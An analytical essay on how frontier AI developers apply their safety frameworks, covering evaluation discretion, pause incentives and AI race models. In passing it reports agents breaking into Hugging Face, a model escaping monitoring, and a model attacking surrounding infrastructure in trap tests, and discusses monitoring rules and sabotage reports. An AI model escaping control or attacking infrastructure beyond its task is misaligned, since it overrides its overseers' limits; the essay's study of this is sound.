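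The Commission's figures imply an extra 5 to 9 per cent on the price of an ordinary system, so they are almost no help in estimating a frontier developer's costs. Anthropic's 6 per cent doesn't separate compliance from research the company would have done anyway, and the company's prospectus doesn't disclose what it spends on safety. Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive" in the prospectus, but the document's purpose is to warn investors about anything that might reduce profits. None of the figures measures diversion or the effort that goes into satisfying the letter of a rule, the two problems that worry Karnofsky most.

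### Checklists in surgery

Surgeons have measured paperwork and safety separately. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied a 19-item checklist introduced at eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams had to confirm, for example, the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

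Ontario then made its hospitals report publicly on whether they used a surgical safety checklist, and the hospitals reported almost complete compliance. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and neither change was statistically significant.

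The patient safety expert Lucian Leape argued that Ontario's surgical checklist had failed because many teams weren't really using it. *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy et al., 2012) found the same problem at a hospital whose records showed 100 per cent compliance with the checks before the first incision. In the 142 children's operations the researchers watched, teams carried out an average of four of the 13 checks and never carried out all of them.

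There are other explanations. Ontario's hospitals had lower death rates to begin with, and three months is a short time to learn a new routine. The first study also had no control group. But a later trial at two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, and the complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. A checklist can evidently make patients much safer when teams carry it out, but records can show perfect compliance even if teams skip the checks.

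AI developers have a harder time than hospitals telling whether a new rule reduces risk, because they can't count catastrophes before and after it. They have to judge a safeguard by an indirect measure, such as how long a paid attacker needs to get past it.

### Telling a useful requirement from an idle one

One way to judge a requirement is to ask whether a team doing the least its wording allows would still have to reduce the risk. If so, the requirement is useful, provided that a willing team could meet it in time and had nothing much better to do. A surgical team can tick a box on a checklist without checking anything, but a team that has to keep paid attackers from getting answers about biological weapons must build a filter that works fairly well. Under the looser reading of ASL-3 security, a team doing the minimum could have left out the limits on outgoing data, and no team could have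 met the requirement to keep out state attackers.

When they drafted the Roadmap, Karnofsky and his colleagues similarly asked who would have to take part in each goal and whether those people thought they could do it. They also imagined futures in which they would wish they had spent the effort on something else.

Judging requirements by what they achieve when a team does the minimum to comply is too strict for some that work well in a sincere company. Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's report about its ASL-3 safeguards, says that gathering the information in one place showed the team its biggest weaknesses. A team that only wanted to produce a report would have learned much less.

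The requirement in RSP 3.4 to publish regular Risk Reports has the same problem. Anthropic's first report, published in February 2026, is more than 100 pages long. A team that wanted to save effort could copy most of it into the next report and change the figures. Painter worries that companies will publish detailed evaluations and nobody will read them. But METR read the August report closely enough to calculate, from Anthropic's own figures, how much AI had sped up the company's research. A requirement to publish the figures and assumptions behind each main conclusion would make such analysis easier, and would be harder for a lazy team to satisfy than a requirement to publish a report. Anthropic would have to withhold some of this information for security, but it could give that part to a reviewer.

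OpenAI's monitoring rule, which the company intends to include in the rewritten Preparedness Framework, does better in one respect. Before the accident at Hugging Face, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which left out the model that escaped. The new rule removes that judgement by requiring monitoring for any model at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier model Sol whenever reinforcement learning or evaluations involve tools. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

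The weak point is OpenAI's target of raising an alert within 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when the monitoring system flags worrying activity, so OpenAI could meet the target every time even if the system missed nine incidents in ten. OpenAI could fix this by staging incidents without warning on-call staff, then publishing the share that its monitors catch.

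## How companies use discretion in evaluations and release decisions

OpenAI's monitoring rule applies to any model at least as capable as Sol, so OpenAI has to judge how capable each new model is. Developers make many such judgements between a model's first test and its release, mostly before outsiders know the model exists. OpenAI published fairly detailed accounts of how it handled Astra, so Astra is a good case to study.

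### Astra from test to release

The company first has to decide what counts as a new model. Developers keep training and adjusting their models, and each version may need its own tests. OpenAI held back some training for "future versions of Astra" and will have to decide how far its test results for the first version apply to them. The UK's AI Security Institute faced the same problem when it considered testing "proxy" models, which resemble the final product but are ready sooner. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls the definition of similarity an open scientific question.

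Testers then decide how hard to try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reported Astra's results with the wider access it gives approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. If OpenAI had tested only the version for ordinary customers, Astra would have refused more requests and looked less dangerous.

Someone also has to decide which results count as crossing the threshold. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. But neither test has a pass mark for Critical. A model reaches that level if it can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened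 real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. The expert assessments that OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system, so a company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that two systems aren't "many".

OpenAI had acted before it reached this conclusion. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had decided the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor the model wherever it acted as an agent. OpenAI could have waited for clear proof, which took another 25 days.

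The company must also judge whether its safeguards are good enough. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol, and OpenAI has other filters behind the model. The framework's phrase "sufficiently minimized" doesn't settle whether that refusal rate is high enough. OpenAI also set traps to see whether the models would attack the surrounding infrastructure when they couldn't solve a task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. How reassuring this is depends on the number of tests. The true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent after 20 tests without an attempt, or about 1 per cent after 300 (at 95 per cent confidence).

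Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on who gets the model. The Frontier Model Forum writes that it depends partly on how a company deploys the model and on the broader risk landscape. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber features.

Company executives usually approve releases at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but thezvi objects that a bad Risk Report wouldn't stop Anthropic's executives from approving one. He would require the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any substantial increase in capabilities, and would also give some technical staff a veto.

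A company that leans slightly towards release at each of these six points can end up much more permissive than it intended. Suppose each point independently gives a dangerous model a 10 per cent chance of slipping through. The company will then catch only about 53 of every 100 dangerous models (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), even though each judgement looked reasonable.

### How a harsher consequence can distort the measurement

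Karnofsky thinks the threat of a pause under Anthropic's old policy made such leaning more likely. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. When a reader took the pressure as a sign of bad governance, he replied that he meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and compared it to people's reluctance to admit they were wrong.

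This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a company would lose $100m if it cleared a model that turned out to have crossed a threshold. If crossing the threshold means adding filters that cost $10m, the company does best to declare a crossing whenever the chance of one is at least 10 per cent. If it means a pause that costs $80m, the company does best to declare a crossing only if the chance is at least 80 per cent. So when the evidence suggests a 50 per cent chance, the company will report a crossing if the rule requires filters, but not if it requires a pause.

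The harsh rule can remove less risk than the mild one. If ten models have chances of 5, 15, 25 per cent and so on up to 95 of having crossed the threshold, the mild rule has the company add filters to nine of them, of which 4.95 are dangerous on average. If the filters remove half the risk, this is equivalent to making about 2.5 dangerous models safe. The harsh rule has the company pause only the last two, of which 1.8 are dangerous on average. Even if a pause removes all the risk from a model, the harsh rule removes more risk overall only if the filters remove less than about 36 per cent.

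Williams and Freund also mention this incentive, and point out that using the old escape clause would have created another. If Anthropic had relaxed its safeguards because of what rivals were doing, it would have wanted to argue that its own model added little to the overall risk, even if the model added a lot.

Karnofsky's solution was to remove the automatic consequence, which he thinks will make it easier for people to be honest in a Risk Report. A critic answered that the pressure remains, because a company still has a lot to lose by admitting that its product is dangerous, and will have more to lose as its models improve. thezvi takes up the critic's further point that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure abilities that might force it to pause, its attempt to govern itself has failed, though he gives the company credit for noticing the problem.

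Karnofsky's argument has since had one small test. Once crossing the research threshold no longer led to a pause in most circumstances, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky would predict this, but companies that sell shares can be sued for leaving out a risk, so Anthropic had another reason to disclose it.

Outside evaluators could remove the pressure without softening the consequence. In the example, an evaluator with nothing to lose from a pause could apply the 10 per cent standard and still require a pause. This would deal with 4.95 of the five dangerous models, twice as many as the mild rule. It would also mean nine pauses, costing $720m in total, and about four of them would be for models that weren't dangerous. That cost would tempt a company to rewrite the rule or find a more lenient evaluator, so an independent evaluator would help only if the company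 couldn't easily do either.

*Independent Evaluations*, by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, gives some support to both sides. It warns that organisations may be more forgiving when they evaluate themselves, and says that other fields have needed independent checks. But it also found companies' internal evaluations more mature than independent ones, and suggested that pressure to open up to outsiders could make self-examination less rigorous. For example, employees may record fewer doubts if they expect critics to read their notes.

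### Three disputed releases

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases in which companies seem to have used their discretion loosely. The article, which is also the source of the companies' replies below, appeared in a newsletter of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks whether AI companies follow their safety policies.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3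 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model from the start.

Gallagher compares Deep Think with the ordinary model, not with the previous Deep Think, so some of the jump in the score may have come from the extra reasoning time. A higher score on reasoning puzzles also doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous. But a rise of more than 50 points is hard to call immaterial. If Google ran the further evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate. Outsiders couldn't tell, because they didn't know which model they were using and had no results to check.

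xAI had left itself less room. Under the framework it published in August 2025, it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they don't believe. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI said the rule didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. The number had settled which score was too high, but xAI could still argue about which models it covered.

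xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves a score like this by about 1.6 points, so the model's true rate could easily be above 50. The company may have made the model more honest, or it may have adjusted it until it passed. A single score can't distinguish the two.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, centered on one sentence in OpenAI's framework. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI had said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, which it defined partly as the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws. Critics said that the High label also required safeguards against the model itself acting against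 its developers' intentions. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. It said it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and thezvi both concluded that the wording was clear. Before the release, nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to decide what the framework meant.

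OpenAI may have been right about what it had meant, but if safeguards are required only for models with a certain ability, and the company can't test for that ability, it may never have to introduce them. This reading made OpenAI's uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex a reason for fewer safeguards, although six months later the company treated its uncertainty about Astra as a reason for more.

### Ruling out a threshold by survey

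Anthropic faced a similar uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before it rewrote its policy. The lower of its two research thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, and lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, quotes the company as saying that these tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the more dangerous level of autonomy. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one task with an experimental setup, far above the task's 100-fold threshold.

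Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the research threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. If one in ten employees thought the model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them nearly one time in five. The result would also affect the respondents' own employer.

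Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's conclusion, because a model can double a researcher's output and still be unable to replace her. But estimates that vary this much are a poor substitute for a test.

Anthropic responded by doing much of what the threshold would have required. It prepared a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and gave the redacted passages to technical staff and some outside reviewers. METR (2026) reviewed the report, including Anthropic's claims that it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. This fits Karnofsky's account quite well. The company accepted the threshold's mild consequence without saying that the model had crossed it, perhaps because saying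 so would have brought the next threshold's heavier requirements closer.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi found the company's reliance on the survey alarming, though he thought its system was still better than everyone else's. In the second part of his review, he wrote that the company was right to release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but that its process was breaking down and wasn't on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5.

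### Findings that cost the company something

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 although it could not show whether the risk was low or high.

The policy's wording probably made a difference here. Under the version in force, Anthropic could release a model without ASL-3 only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the policy had required ASL-3 only for models proven dangerous, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 without the extra safeguards and still followed its own rules. The same policy applied to Opus 4.6, but by then Anthropic accepted a survey as evidence that the model was far enough from the thresholds.

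The decision on Opus 4 was also easier than it sounds because Anthropic had already built the filters and security measures, partly because its policy required them. Activating them therefore didn't delay the release. The policy may have had its biggest effect in the two years before the decision.

OpenAI's decision on Astra caused more disruption, and the company attributed it partly to its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. A few days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

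But OpenAI's agents had also recently broken into Hugging Face, and the company gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for its stricter approach. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered several of OpenAI's latest models, and the company later described it as a response to the break-in. Other measures applied only to Astra. OpenAI began to monitor all of Astra's tool use once it had decided on 7 August that the model might be Critical, and it restricted access to Astra's cyber features because of what the model could do. The framework probably caused these measures, or at least determined when OpenAI took them.

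The framework required safeguards during development at the Critical level but still left most of their content to OpenAI. OpenAI had to work out much of it in August and said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing text. A company that had just had such an accident might well have done the same without a framework. But without one, it would have been less likely to announce its doubts the next morning, before it had finished testing, because there would have been no named level for the model to reach.

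The finding also had commercial advantages. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. A customer looking for flaws in its own systems may be attracted to a model that its developer considers dangerously good at finding them. But OpenAI also had to delay parts of Astra's development and accept that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Axios noted that this could include work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that interrupted tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

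### The six decisions compared

| Case | Clause | Room it left | Decision | Who could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No release without ASL-3 unless the model is "sufficiently far away" from thresholds | How far is far enough | Activated ASL-3 without proof of high risk | The public could read Anthropic's reasoning |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No deployment if the model lies more than half the time on MASK | Which models the rule covers | Released at 71.9 per cent | Anyone who compared the score with the rule |
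| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Written case about misalignment if the model can replace an entry-level researcher | What evidence rules this out | Found the threshold not crossed, but wrote a sabotage report | METR, technical staff and some other reviewers |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment at High, according to critics | Whether the model must also be able to act alone for long periods | Released without the full safeguards | Readers could dispute the wording, but nobody could settle it |
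| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | What counts as an update, and whether to publish | First relied on earlier evaluations, then said it had done more | Only Google knew which model was running |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | Safeguards during development at Critical | Whether doubt is enough, and which safeguards suffice | Restricted work on the model, then named it Critical | OpenAI planned tests by government agencies and safety organisations |

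These cases show that discretion can matter even when a company has published a number, and that one company can treat similar doubts in opposite ways. They can't show how often companies abuse their discretion, because three of the disputed cases come from a watchdog that looks for violations, and both findings that went against a company's interests come from companies that chose to announce them. A company that quietly held back a model, or followed every rule before releasing one, probably wouldn't appear in either group, and neither would a company whose framework was too vague for anyone to accuse it of a breach. Google and xAI drew criticism partly because they had written something critics could quote.

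Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it activated ASL-3, and OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement that rated the model Critical. Neither company had to keep a finished model off the market for long, so these cases don't show what either would do if its safeguards took a year to put in place.

Researchers would get a fairer sample by starting with releases instead of complaints. They could take every major model that these four companies released in a given year, find the clause that applied to each, and compare it with what the company published. They could do most of this from public documents, though they would miss the models that companies use only internally.

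## How competition affects what companies will promise

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards for Opus 4 and Astra without falling far behind competitors. A promise that could hold a model back for a year is riskier, because the harm to the developer depends largely on what rivals do during that year. Developers have therefore made some of their strictest promises conditional on how other developers behave. How much such a promise achieves, if anything, depends on what the rivals want.

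### Three games

Suppose two developers each choose between a strict policy, which would delay a dangerous model, and a flexible one, which leaves the decision about whether to delay for later. The table ranks a developer's results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Result | Prisoner's dilemma (both developers) | Assurance game (both developers) | Unwilling rival: the careful developer | Unwilling rival: the rival |
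| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are strict | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| It is strict, the other is flexible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is flexible, the other is strict | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Both are flexible | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better with a flexible policy whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points when they could have had 3 if both were strict. Suppose one developer promises to be strict as long as the other is. If the other believes the promise, it will be strict, because that gets it 3 points instead of 2. But the first developer could then get 4 points by breaking its promise, so the promise works only if someone enforces it or the other developer can retaliate.

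Retaliation has to come quickly to deter cheating. Suppose the two developers choose again every month, and each month there is a 10 per cent chance that the race ends. A developer that secretly breaks its promise gains a point a month until the other finds out, then loses a point a month because both are flexible. It can expect to gain from cheating only if discovery takes at least seven months.

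In the assurance game, neither developer gains by breaking the promise, because both do best when both are strict. With these points, a developer should be strict if the other is at least 50 per cent likely to be. That confidence is harder to reach with more rivals if one flexible rival is enough to spoil the result. If each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of being strict, the chance that all of them are strict is 51 per cent with three rivals and 41 per cent with four.

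Conditional promises can also fail in the assurance game. If each developer has promised to be strict once the other is, both can stay flexible forever without breaking their word. Either could end this by visibly becoming strict first.

If a rival would rather race than have both developers slow down, a conditional promise doesn't change its behaviour, and both developers stay flexible. The careful developer still does better than if it had promised unconditionally to be strict, which would have left it with 1 point and its rival with 4. Making the rival strict would require changing what it gains from racing, for instance by passing a law.

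### Which game the developers are playing

Anthropic justifies version 3 of its RSP by describing a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Its argument is that being strict alone is the worst result, but that is true in all three games, so it doesn't show which one Anthropic is in. That depends on what its rivals would do if everyone else were strict.

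Karnofsky has denied that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that too many people in AI don't want to slow down at all and would be pleased if Anthropic dropped out. In the table's terms, he thinks Anthropic faces unwilling rivals.

Some public statements suggest an assurance game instead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and observes that each firm seems to want to slow down only if its rivals do. But Amodei also called an enforceable agreement "very hard", and an executive who expects no agreement can support one without expecting to have to pause,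 so an executive unwilling to pause might well have given the same answers.

Economists have found a similar division between governments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. In one of its four cases, both would prefer to pause together, but each fears that the other will take advantage. In another, racing is the only stable outcome, because each state fears its rival's head start more than it fears catastrophe.

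### A race with one winner

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published as a working paper in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

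A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

If none of the n teams knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), capped at 1, which is full safety. Here e is the enmity between teams and μ is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Adding two more teams would raise it to 75 per cent. With only two teams, halving the enmity would remove the risk, because neither would gain enough from winning to take any chances. A higher μ would also reduce the risk.

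More information makes the race more dangerous. If the two fully hostile teams each know their own capability, each sets its safety level at half that capability (s = c/2), and the winner's safety level averages one third. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. A leader that knows it is barely ahead will take hardly any precautions, because otherwise its rival could overtake it by taking even fewer.

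In this model of competition, a company that publishes how capable its AI systems are could make its rivals less careful. But each team chooses only once and can't respond to what the others do. Real developers can watch a rival for years. Without that ability, a promise to be strict if others are strict would be useless.

### Slowing down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, in which case both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

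Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual risk does. In one of their examples, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm gains twice as much from its own progress as it loses from equal progress by its rival. The firms always race if the effective hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or keep pace with safety research, and either outcome is stable. Above 1, it is no longer in both firms' interest to race.

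The middle range resembles the assurance game. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn about 16 per cent more by keeping pace with safety than by racing. But in an example with a small leader and a rival that races regardless, the leader would lose about 1.5 per cent by slowing down until the rival caught up, so it races too. Below 0.5, racing together is more profitable than slowing down together, so both firms act like that rival. Racing may still be wrong for society, since the firms count only their own lost profits and not the harm to others.

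Firms are again tempted to cheat when they can hide their progress. If a firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a delay, the rival can speed up in secret and build a lead that it will keep even if the firm responds as soon as it finds out. In the middle range, restraint holds only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard and the same profits as before, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 lets the firms tolerate a delay about seven times as long, because racing is less attractive. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR see their internal research, which would shorten the delay.

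Faster detection isn't always better. In the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm would like to be the second to stop. Quick detection makes it less risky to wait until a rival has stopped. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that the other is rational and not a type that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, better transparency can therefore keep firms from stopping early, and even more transparency can make them willing to stop early again. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

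If two developers each promise to adopt a safety measure only after the other does, both will wait. They could avoid this by agreeing to start on the same date, or one could take a small step first and promise a larger one if the other follows.

### How far one company's restraint goes

A company might still do some good by being strict on its own. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much good using a model of three labs racing from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts. The lab that gets there first is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any lab ends the game for all three.

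Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule for all three labs, the delay would be acceptable if it lowered the hazard by 0.25 per cent, just enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it requires a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 per cent. Fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, far more than indifference to the harm done to rivals, and brings the total to about 8.3 per cent.

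In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they agreed on a common rule that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 per cent. If only one lab followed this rule, the others would cut the share they put into capability research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve.

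Most of this improvement comes from nearly removing one of the three sources of danger, which would have cut the risk to about 61 per cent even if the other two labs hadn't responded. Their response to the first lab's example lowers it by only about four more points. Gan also finds that rivals may speed up when one lab slows down slightly, if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

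Promises about safety work have a similar weakness if they don't also limit speed. In Gan's model, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. A lab that promised excellent safeguards could use some of the added safety to justify moving sooner.

These numbers depend heavily on an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Gan assumes 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers the risk only to 3.8 per cent, so there is less to gain from coordination. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model can therefore be used to work out what would follow if the prize drives the race, but not to test whether it does.

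A company may also promise more than it can deliver if it wants to be safe without falling behind competitors. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly danger and also limit how late new capabilities arrive. A company that promises both faces much the same problem. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab does nothing but safety research, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months.

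If the lab can accept a 12-month delay, it has 30 months in total, and safety research must be at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30). With a six-month delay, the minimum rises to 72 per cent, and with no delay it is 96 per cent. These minimums are too low, because they leave no computing power for developing the model.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a company can't know in advance whether it can keep its promises both to limit risk and to keep up with rivals. An escape clause tied to rivals determines which promise takes priority. The clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI have written allow the company to accept more risk in order to keep up. A company could instead agree to lose its lead if the risk stays too high, but this would amount to a pause commitment.

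### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave in a race. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

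Unsafe choices also raised a participant's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Someone who always chose the unsafe option faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. Their general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

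After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a participant would choose the unsafe option were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. This result was fairly robust, but the researchers had not predicted it, so it is exploratory.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Among participants who had chosen safely in the previous round, those who were further behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among those who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

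If developers behave like these participants, a company that loosens its commitments could lead others to do the same, even if the danger hasn't changed. But the participants risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and the public. They also decided quickly and alone, without a board, a safety team or a published policy.

### What the frameworks say about rivals

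Developers have worded their conditions about rivals differently. The table uses the February 2025 frameworks from Google DeepMind and Meta, which both companies have since revised.

| Developer | What triggers the clause | Evidence needed | What the company must announce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, for delaying a highly capable model | It has a significant lead, or every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it is safe | Clear or strong evidence about competitors | If it accepts high risk partly because rivals pose the same risk, a comparison in its Risk Report |
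| OpenAI, for relaxing its requirements | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms that the risk landscape has changed and that overall risk won't meaningfully rise | A public acknowledgement |
| Google DeepMind, for not adopting its protocols | Other developers don't adopt similar ones | None stated in the clause | Nothing in the clause |
| Meta, for treating a model as less dangerous | The model doesn't "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome | Meta's own comparison with what is already available | Nothing specific |

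OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check, because a rival's release is public and OpenAI has to say when it uses the clause. Google DeepMind kept the most discretion. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others across the field adopt similar ones, but it didn't say how many others would have to do so or how similar their protocols would have to be.

Meta's condition is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of a dangerous model. If a rival has already released a system that can help with a certain attack, Meta's system no longer uniquely enables that attack. Meta can then release its own system without invoking an exception or announcing anything. This makes some sense because a second copy of a freely available tool may add little danger. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful company decides when the others can release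 their systems.

OpenAI has also made a promise in the opposite direction, to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to start helping it. This promise, which is in OpenAI's charter and is quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), is far more demanding than any in the table. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close is close enough, so it is hard to imagine a rival holding the company to it.

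### Which policy applies when nobody knows

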